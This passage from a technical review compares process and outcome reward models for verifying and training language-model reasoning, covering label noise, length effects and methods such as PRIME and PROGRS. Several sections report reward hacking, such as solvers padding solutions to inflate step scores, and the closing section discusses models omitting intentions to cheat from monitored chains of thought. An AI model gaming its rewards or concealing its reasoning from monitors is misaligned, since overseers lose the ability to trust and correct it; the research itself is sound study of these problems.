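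expected squared error ≥ (σ² − 2kρ) × T

Here T is the number of steps and σ² is the average variance of the error on one step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that cancel out. In it, k is the maximum number of steps between two related errors, and ρ limits how strongly they can offset each other. With σ² = 0.01 and no cancelling, the bound is 0.1 for 10 steps and 0.4 for 40 steps, so the score would typically be wrong by a factor of at least 1.4 for the shorter solution and 1.9 for the longer one. The bound for a generative PRM has an extra term because its written checks vary from one attempt to the next. The bound for an ORM doesn't contain T.

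Much of this contrast comes from the proof's assumptions. Lee and colleagues assume that the variance of an ORM's error stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the solution's length, although an ORM also has more to read in a longer solution. They also assume that a correct final step means every earlier step was correct, which excludes solutions that recover from a mistake. The proof multiplies step scores while the main experiments use the minimum, but this difference probably matters little, since both rules gave 64.9% with Llama-3.1-8B.

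The experiments only partly support the length argument. When the verifiers accepted or rejected each solution, the PRMs' F1 fell more than the ORMs' as solutions got longer. But this test used a fixed cut-off of 0.5. Longer solutions tend to have a lower minimum step score, so a PRM rejects more of the sound ones, even if it still ranks them above faulty ones.

Choosing the best of several solutions depends only on the ranking. For this task, Lee and colleagues compared the average solution length in each subject with each verifier's gain over majority voting:

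| Verifier | Correlation between solution length and gain |
|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 0.32 |
| Discriminative PRM | −0.06 |
| Generative ORM | 0.40 |
| Generative PRM | −0.61 |

With 14 subjects, a correlation must exceed about 0.53 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and only the generative PRM's correlation does. The discriminative PRM's gain had almost no relation to length, so length is a poor explanation for why that model failed to beat the ORM at choosing answers.

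### Solutions that recover from a mistake

Longer solutions also give a solver more room to make a mistake and correct it. Under the instructions for VersaPRM's labelling model, a good step could correct an earlier mistake. But the PRM trains only on steps up to the first bad one, so it never learns from these corrections.

Lee and colleagues tested the verifiers on the 15.3% of ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer, and the PRMs did especially badly. Increasing the base model from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters improved the ORMs but made the PRMs worse, perhaps because a larger model learns more thoroughly that one bad step makes a solution wrong.

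This test favours ORMs by design. Every solution in it has a right answer, so any rejection counts as an error, even if the PRM has correctly found the wrong step. Some of these solutions may also end in remembered answers rather than recoveries from a mistake. An ORM's acceptance of these solutions is useful for choosing an answer, but a PRM's rejection may be more useful for checking whether an argument is sound.

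One of the paper's training examples for the generative ORM shows how this tolerance can hide an error. In a law question, a shopper sees that a display case is about to fall on a stranger and does nothing. The solution argues that she had no duty to act, but it also wrongly states that Good Samaritan laws protect people who fail to help, when they protect people who do help. The written check gives the correct version of the law but agrees with the answer without mentioning the solution's mistake, which a strict step checker should have flagged.

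The team also tested whether ORMs recognise right answers without using the reasoning. They replaced the intermediate steps of each solution with steps from other solutions and kept the last step, which contains the answer. The ORMs' scores dropped significantly, and more so for the larger models, so the ORMs use the intermediate steps. But steps from a different solution are easy to recognise as out of place. A harder test would change one number or one legal rule and leave the rest intact.

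### Noisy labels and missing solutions

Lee and colleagues' other explanation is that the step labels outside mathematics contain many errors. To test the effect of such errors, they randomly flipped some of the human step labels in PRM800K. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to these errors, while the generative PRM was more robust.

However, a language model's labelling errors are unlikely to be random. It may misapply the same legal rule in every solution that uses it, and a PRM can learn a consistent mistake more easily than a random one. Some steps also have no clear label. In a training example for the generative PRM, a neighbour testifies that someone "frequently" did something, and the question is whether this proves a habit. The check includes a caveat that some jurisdictions might require more regularity, but it still accepts every step.

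The generative PRM handled random errors well, so the team looked for another cause of its poor results outside mathematics and found one in the filter that selects the written checks. A check passes only if it matches every step label up to the first bad step, which is harder in a long solution. If QwQ-32B has an independent 95% chance of matching each label, its check of a correct solution would pass the filter 77% of the time for five steps but only 36% for 20.

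As a result, the generative PRM trained on solutions that were shorter than those in the test set. The table shows how many checks remained for each generative verifier and how much the solution lengths in its training data differed from those in the test data. This difference is given as the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average change in length needed to make one set match the other.

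| Subject | Checks kept, ORM | Checks kept, PRM | Length difference, ORM | Length difference, PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 37.0% | 13.5% | 3.61 | 12.74 |
| Chemistry | 71.9% | 30.1% | 1.13 | 6.92 |
| Physics | 77.0% | 34.2% | 1.20 | 5.95 |
| Mathematics | 70.3% | 30.8% | 0.28 | 4.66 |
| Law | 51.6% | 22.7% | 0.09 | 1.28 |
| Health | 40.5% | 27.7% | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Psychology | 28.3% | 22.8% | 0.22 | 0.74 |
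| History | 28.4% | 26.0% | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| All 14 subjects | 51.1% | 28.0% | 0.53 | 3.08 |

The generative PRM's gain over majority voting tended to be smaller in subjects where this difference was larger (correlation −0.63). The other verifiers' gains had no clear relation to the difference.

The differences are largest in engineering, chemistry, physics and mathematics, and smallest in history and psychology, so the filter did the most damage in subjects that involve calculation. The generative PRM's weakness therefore can't be explained mainly by step checking working in mathematics but failing in the humanities.

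### Would better step labels change the result?

If poor labels caused the tie between the discriminative verifiers, better labels should put the PRM ahead. In their revision, Lee and colleagues replaced about 60% of the step labels with labels from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a stronger model. A parsing problem apparently left the rest unchanged. Separately, they relaxed the filter for the generative PRM so that it kept a check if the check accepted every step of a solution with a right answer, or found at least one fault in a solution with a wrong answer. The table gives best-of-16 accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B as the solver.

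| Verifier | Original training data | New step labels | Relaxed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ORM | 65.4% | – | – |
| Discriminative PRM | 65.6% | 66.6% | – |
| Generative ORM | 70.0% | – | – |
| Generative PRM | 64.3% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

With the new labels, the discriminative PRM scored 1.2 points higher than the discriminative ORM. This is the expected direction, but the same verifiers' scores differ by up to 0.7 points between two of the paper's tables, and the new labels made the PRM slightly worse with two or four solutions. The experiment also provides little evidence about law. After the relabelling, the share of checks that passed the generative PRM's filter rose by 35 points in mathematics but by only one point in law, so either Gemini mostly agreed with the old labels for law or few of them were replaced.

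The relaxed filter removed about two-fifths of the gap in length difference between the two generative verifiers, but only a tenth of the gap in accuracy. Under this filter, the final answer determines which checks the generative PRM learns from, as it does for the generative ORM, so noisy step labels can hardly explain the remaining five-point accuracy gap. The most likely cause is the format, in which the verifier judges one step at a time and stops at the first fault. This is evidence against one way of using step feedback, but it doesn't show that judging steps is unhelpful.

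The comparison between mathematics and the other subjects doesn't isolate the effect of subject, because the labels for both types of verifier also changed, even though the protocol was shared. In mathematics, people labelled the steps for the PRM, and a solution counted as good for the ORM only if those same people had accepted every step. Across the 14 subjects, a language model labelled the steps for the PRM, while the ORM learned from the answer key and so trained on exactly what the test measures. These changes alone could turn a lead for the PRM into a tie. Researchers could measure the effect of the labels with the subject held constant by having both people and a language model label the same mathematical solutions.

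The training method probably matters less, at least for the discriminative verifiers. Doubling the rank of the LoRA adapters, which increases their capacity, raised accuracy by 0.5 points for the discriminative PRM and 0.3 for the generative one. Lee and colleagues did not try training all the weights. They used only supervised training, leaving out reinforcement learning because it would have introduced more differences between the verifiers. That omission matters more for generative verifiers, which could have used reinforcement learning to learn from whether their own verdicts were right instead of imitating QwQ-32B.

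A more important limit is that every question had an answer a program could check. The revision also covers GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MedQA (medical examinations) and LEXam (law examinations), but most of the analysis concerns MMLU-Pro, where each question has up to ten options. Labelling solutions to such questions for an ORM takes almost no effort. In open-ended work, an expert would have to judge the whole document, and after reading it that closely may need little extra time to mark the faulty passages.

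Lee and colleagues still recommend a discriminative PRM, which is trained on step labels, when solutions are short, labels are clean and speed matters. They recommend a generative ORM when subjects are mixed or solutions are long.

### Proposed repairs

No study appears to have repeated the comparison with step labels from lawyers or doctors, or on open-ended tasks. Three papers propose remedies for the suspected causes, but test them only on mathematics.

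The remedy for noisy labels comes from *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which starts with completion labels like Math-Shepherd's. A judging model then reads each successful completion, and any completion that succeeded by explicitly correcting the step counts as a failure for that step. If three of eight completions from a wrong step reach the right answer, all by fixing the mistake, the step's label changes from good to bad, although the solutions that recovered may still be good.

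Next, the team trains a PRM on the corrected labels and compares its scores with them. If a score differs from its label by more than a set amount, the score replaces the label. The team then trains again. For example, if the PRM scores a step labelled 0 at 0.9, the label might change to 0.9.

| Method | Average F1 on ProcessBench | Average best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | – | 75.8% |
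| PRM with the original completion labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| PRM after correction by the judging model | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| PRM after correction and repeated retraining | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Cleaner labels made the PRM much better at finding mistakes, but only brought it level with majority voting at choosing answers. The retraining stage could also work on model-written labels in other subjects, but it assumes that when the PRM strongly disagrees with a label, the label is usually wrong. Xie and colleagues justify this assumption by arguing that little noise is left after the first stage. In VersaPRM's data, roughly a quarter of the solutions may have a wrong label, so the PRM could make many of the same errors and retraining would reinforce them.

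Another approach is to use later steps when judging earlier ones. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, have a PRM read each solution twice, once forwards and once with the steps in reverse order. The second reading scores a step from the question and the steps that come after it. A small added network then decides how much weight each reading gets:

step score = w × forward score + (1 − w) × backward score

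If the forward score is 0.8, the backward score is 0.3 and w is 0.4, the step gets a score of 0.5. The method needs roughly twice the computation but takes only about 5% longer, because the readings can run in parallel.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter base model, average F1 on ProcessBench rose from 24.6 to 30.2, an increase of 23%. The paper reports a 37.7% improvement because it averages 12 separate percentage gains, the largest of which came where the original PRM had scored very low. Reading a solution backwards may help a PRM detect that a later step contradicts an earlier one. It is less suited to crediting solutions that recover from a mistake, because a solution's score is still that of its worst step.

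The PRM by Gan and colleagues does credit recoveries, because it estimates separate break and repair probabilities for each step. To measure how much the repair estimate contributes, they fixed it at zero. They also trained one version with only step labels and another with only whole-solution labels.

| Version | Best-of-N | Guided beam search | F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 74.4% | 72.2% | 65.8 |
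| No repair | 73.6% | 68.9% | 64.5 |
| Step labels only | 72.0% | 59.7% | 58.3 |
| Whole-solution labels only | 74.2% | 69.5% | 56.2 |

Removing repair did the most harm in beam search, which uses the PRM to assess whether a partial solution is still worth continuing. Whole-solution labels alone were nearly enough for choosing among finished solutions, which agrees with Lee and colleagues' results in other subjects. Adding step labels helped far more with finding mistakes, raising F1 on ProcessBench by almost ten points.

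This method could suit subjects such as law and medicine because it needs relatively few step labels, but its repair estimates would be harder to trust there. PRM800K has few labels after the first mistake, so Gan and colleagues tested the estimates by having Qwen3-32B label about 10,000 pairs of steps. Steps that corrected an error generally got higher repair scores than steps that left it in place. A similar test in law would need someone to judge whether a later argument makes up for an earlier mistake, which is harder than checking that a corrected calculation is right.

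## What changes when step feedback is used to train the solver?

So far, the verifiers have mostly chosen among finished solutions or looked for mistakes in them. Training a solver on step scores is riskier because the solver learns to write whatever scores well, including steps that the scorer overrates. DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) for this and gave them up. Two later methods reportedly achieved gains by tying step rewards to correct answers, but they were tested only on mathematics and programming.

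### How a step score enters training

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the solver writes several solutions to each problem. As with RLP's thoughts, a solution becomes more likely if its advantage is positive, but GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

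Suppose the solver makes four attempts at the face-mask problem and only one reaches 12. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right solution has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the claim that there are two days in a day as strongly as the sound multiplication before it. If all four attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the solver learns nothing from them.

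Step rewards can help with both problems. Typically, the credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the solution, minus a baseline. A nonsensical step can then lose credit even if the answer is right, and the solver can still learn from the better of two failed attempts.

Training the solver on step feedback can repeatedly reinforce the PRM's mistakes. Suppose the PRM overrates a faulty step that appears in 1% of the solver's solutions. When the PRM is used only to choose the best of 16 solutions, at least one candidate contains that step 15% of the time, and this share doesn't rise because the solver doesn't change. In training, each appearance earns extra reward, which makes the step more likely to appear again. If each round doubled its frequency, 64% of solutions would contain it after six rounds.

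Ranking uses only the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, points out that an accurate reward model can still train a solver poorly if it gives nearly equal rewards to all of that solver's solutions. GRPO avoids this by rescaling the rewards, but the rescaling can magnify noise. With two solutions, for example, scores of 0.90 and 0.92 produce the same advantages as scores of 0 and 1.

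### A reward that favours padding

Suppose a PRM scores the two steps of a solution at 0.9 and 0.3. The solver could fix the weak step, or it could add four harmless restatements, such as "so he uses six masks a day", that score 0.9 each.

| Solution | Sum of step scores | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| The same, plus four restatements | 4.8 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

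The padding quadruples the sum of the step scores and raises their average by a third without improving the reasoning. It doesn't raise the minimum, but a reward based on the minimum discourages extra steps, because each one is another chance of a low score. The solver may therefore learn to pack its reasoning into a few long steps.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

The best-known case against step rewards in training comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released the reasoning model R1 in January 2025. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for right answers and correct formatting. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training.

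In an appendix on failed attempts, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons for not using PRMs:

- It is hard to define a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because models may label steps poorly and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process.

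The first two reasons also count against using PRMs to rank solutions outside mathematics. The third applies only to training, though not only to PRMs, since DeepSeek also avoided learned ORMs for reasoning tasks. The paper accepts that PRMs are good at ranking solutions and guiding search, and that DeepSeek's failures don't prove the approach unworkable. It gives no figures for these experiments, so readers can't judge how good the PRM was.

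DeepSeek used learned rewards to train R1 to be helpful and harmless where no rule could check the response. It added them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training on the preference reward led to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, similarly explains that rule-based rewards come first to establish the reasoning, and learned rewards follow once it is secure.

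Outcome rewards also showed some transfer. DeepSeek's rule-based rewards covered mathematics, programming and logic, yet R1-Zero scored 68.9% on MMLU-Pro, the 14-subject test, compared with 64.4% for its base model. As with RLP, part of this gain may come from learning to reason before answering. But to show that step rewards transfer, researchers would need to find a larger gain than outcome rewards produce on their own.

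### Step rewards from outcome labels

A PRM that keeps learning during training might resist reward hacking, but collecting new step labels for each round would be too expensive. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, avoided step labels altogether. Their method, PRIME, uses a type of reward model from *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) that learns from whole-solution labels but can score every token:

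token reward = β × log(probability in the reward model ÷ probability in the original model)

Both models start as copies of the solver, so at first every reward is zero. The score of a whole solution is the sum of its token rewards, and training raises this sum for solutions that reach the right answer and lowers it for those that don't. Cui and colleagues set β to 0.05, so if the reward model comes to give a token a probability of 0.6 where the original gives 0.3, its reward is about 0.035.

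In each round of PRIME, the solver writes four solutions per problem, and a program checks the answers or runs tests on the code. The reward model learns from those results, and the solver then learns from the token rewards and the outcome reward together. PRIME subtracts an average from each token reward before summing the rewards, so padding a solution raises its total only if the extra tokens score above that average.

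The team trained a seven-billion-parameter solver on mathematics and programming, and compared it after 240 steps with one that learned from outcomes alone.

| Training | Five mathematics benchmarks | Two programming benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 32.4% | 19.8% |
| Outcome rewards only | 42.4% | 27.5% |
| PRIME | 45.7% | 29.3% |

Cui and colleagues report that PRIME beat outcome-only training by 4.1 points overall, 41.0% to 36.9%, but recalculating from the seven individual scores gives outcome-only training an average of 38.1%. Unless one of those scores is a misprint, the lead is 2.9 points. The lead was 3.7 points with longer training and about 4.4 points with more solutions per problem, which makes a real advantage more likely. By the team's own timings, each PRIME step took 28% longer than an outcome-only step, but PRIME needed only 40% as many steps to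 reach the same training reward.

A side experiment shows why a fixed PRM is risky. It used a PRM that was trained in advance on 500,000 additional examples generated by Llama and Qwen models, then frozen while the solver learned. At first this PRM was good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but it got steadily worse, while PRMs that kept learning improved. In effect, training soon turns the solver into a new one, and transfer to a new solver is one of the harder kinds for a PRM. Even when it was updated, the PRM trained in advance led to worse results than one that started as a copy of the solver.

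PRIME's token rewards don't necessarily show where the reasoning is good. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that the reward model learns to score whole solutions but is then used to score partial ones. If the rewards for a two-step solution should total 1, the label fits 0.9 and 0.1 as well as 0.1 and 0.9. Comparing many solutions with steps in common narrows down the split, but only by how often each step leads to a right answer. Nobody checks whether the steps are valid, so PRIME is closer to outcome supervision with finer-grained credit than to supervision by human step labels.

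PRIME also needs outcomes that a program can score. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) describes PRIME as limited to right-or-wrong outcomes, although Cui and colleagues used the share of tests passed as their reward for code. They tested the solver only on the two kinds of task it was trained on, so their results don't show whether PRIME's advantage extends to law or science.

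### Keeping the right answer in control

A fixed PRM can still help if the final answer limits its influence. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) propose a method for this, PROGRS, in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*. They show why the limit is needed with a solver that had to maximise a fraction involving four positive numbers. It assumed all four were equal and got ¾, but the correct maximum is about 0.81. The solution still got a process score of 0.736 because the argument was orderly and most of its steps looked plausible.

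PROGRS adds the process score to the outcome advantage, but for a wrong solution it first subtracts the average process score of all wrong solutions to the same problem. That average was 0.643 here, so the wrong solution's bonus shrank to 0.093. Right solutions keep their full score. Wrong solutions therefore gain nothing on average, but the solver can still learn which of them were better.

The paper argues that this subtraction leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise. That would be true if the average were subtracted from every solution, but the method subtracts it only from the wrong ones. This changes the expected update by removing a push towards wrong answers, as the method is meant to do.

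PROGRS also penalises uneven scores within each group of three steps. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 average 0.70, but the penalty reduces this to 0.47. Three scores of 0.7 have the same average and incur no penalty.

The main experiment trained a solver with 1.5 billion parameters on the hardest problems in MATH. The PRM was a version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM with seven billion parameters. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on four of the six benchmarks.

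| Training | Solutions per problem | MATH (500 problems) | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards only | 8 | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| Outcome rewards only | 16 | 69.7% | 52.0% | 18.8% | 32.0% |
| PROGRS | 8 | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |
| PROGRS without the subtraction | 8 | 67.8% | 54.0% | 20.2% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for uneven scores | 8 | 71.8% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 33.5% |

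Without the subtraction, a solver trained with the same PRM did slightly worse than one trained with outcome rewards on MATH and OlympiadBench, though still better on the other two benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, removing the subtraction made solutions 10% longer and lowered accuracy from 10.7% to 8.3%. One would expect this if the solver learned to raise its PRM scores rather than to solve problems, but a difference this small on so few problems could be chance.

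PROGRS's advantage was less consistent with a seven-billion-parameter solver. It scored 81.5% on MATH, compared with 77.3% for the better outcome-only baseline, but that baseline scored higher on the AMC competition (66.0% to 57.0%) and on both AIME tests. In the main experiment, the PRM was much larger than the solver, so some of the solver's gain may come from learning from a more capable model. The comparison also leaves out most of the computation needed to run the PRM.

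All six benchmarks used to test PROGRS are mathematical, including those that Rezaei Ravari and colleagues describe as out of distribution. PROGRS therefore showed transfer to harder problems and other competitions, but the team did not test it on other subjects. They note that tasks without checkable answers would need another way to separate good solutions from bad, such as feedback from tools or a learned evaluator.

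### Step rewards for a very small solver

A learned PRM can introduce its own errors into training. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, avoided this by having a program compare each step with the worked solutions in GSM8K. A step counted as correct if it matched an expected calculation, and the process reward was the share of correct steps. The team subtracted a penalty when a solution had over 1.5 times as many steps as the worked solution. Their solver was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters.

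The solver was trained with the step-level reward, with a reward for the final answer, and with mixtures of the two. Accuracy was measured on all 1,319 test questions, and the quality of the reasoning on 45. Excess length is the average number of steps the solver used beyond those in the reference solution.

| Reward during training | Accuracy | Valid reasoning | Excess length (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
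| None (original model) | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 |

Training on process rewards alone gave the highest accuracy, but the solver's reasoning was valid on only 10 of the 45 questions, compared with 18 after outcome-only training and 27 with the 90% mixture. This contradicts the abstract, according to which process rewards led to more valid steps and solution lengths closer to the reference. GPT-4o, used as a judge, often found contradictions in the process-only solutions.

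The long solutions look like the padding problem, which the length penalty was evidently too weak to prevent. But on the 45 questions, 64% of the solver's steps earned a reward after process-only training, compared with 79% for the original model. If the solver had successfully exploited the reward, that share should have risen, so some of the extra steps may be unrewarded rambling.

The ten-point lead in accuracy is far larger than sampling error on 1,319 questions. However, each figure comes from a single training run, and Palandye and colleagues call the difference indicative rather than confirmed. An even mixture of process and outcome rewards scored 57.4%, but a mixture with only 10% process reward scored 49.3%, below outcome rewards alone. With one run each, that dip could be due to chance variation in training.

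The process-only solver still got feedback on its final answers, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer. The process reward also penalises valid solutions that differ from the reference. In one problem, the solver must work out how much crepe paper is needed to go around a room 20 feet by 15. If the reference doubles each side and adds the results, a solver that adds the sides first and doubles the sum gets credit only for the final answer, 70.

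Every training and test question came from GSM8K, so this experiment didn't test transfer. The reward would also be hard to use elsewhere, since it needs a worked solution whose steps a program can match. The experiment still shows that even an error-free check of individual calculations can improve the answers while the overall argument gets worse.

### Should training supervise the reasoning itself?

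Lightman and colleagues argued in 2023 that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, instead of using the result as a proxy for good behaviour. They also expected it to make a solver's reasoning easier to follow. Safety measures often reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but process supervision gave better answers in their experiments. However, those experiments only ranked solutions, so they didn't show that the same would hold when training a solver.

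Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, had argued more broadly in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) for building systems from reasoning steps that people can understand and check, rather than optimising systems end to end for results. On questions such as long-term policy, results arrive late and are hard to judge, so they are a poor guide. A system trained on people's first impressions of its advice might learn to give advice that merely looks good. The argument is therefore strongest for the open-ended tasks that have the fewest step labels.

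The result also depends on whether step rewards track what people would endorse on reflection. The PRM in the PROGRS example gave a high score to a wrong argument, and the process-only solver on GSM8K was rewarded for reasoning that was mostly invalid. Human step labels come closer to what people would endorse, but a long training run has to use a learned PRM in their place.

The main argument against rewarding written reasoning is that doing so may make the reasoning less informative about what a model is doing. Developers monitor chains of thought for signs of mistakes or misconduct. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) notes that a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. If training penalises what a solver writes, the solver may stop writing it without changing what it does. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September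 2026), OpenAI lists hiding the chain of thought from automated graders among its practices.

This practice rules out step rewards on the chain of thought but allows feedback on the steps of a proof or legal opinion that the solver presents as its final work. DeepSeek took a mixed approach with R1. It based the helpfulness reward only on the final summary, to limit interference with the reasoning, but based the harmlessness reward on the reasoning as well. DeepSeek also rewarded R1 for keeping its chain of thought in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. Readable reasoning is not necessarily honest, since a chain of thought in perfect English can still omit what a monitor needs to know.

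Ranking solutions with a PRM avoids this conflict because the PRM can reject a solution based on its whole chain of thought without changing how the solver writes later ones. This no longer holds if developers train the solver on the solutions the PRM ranked highest, as Uesato and colleagues did in 2022.
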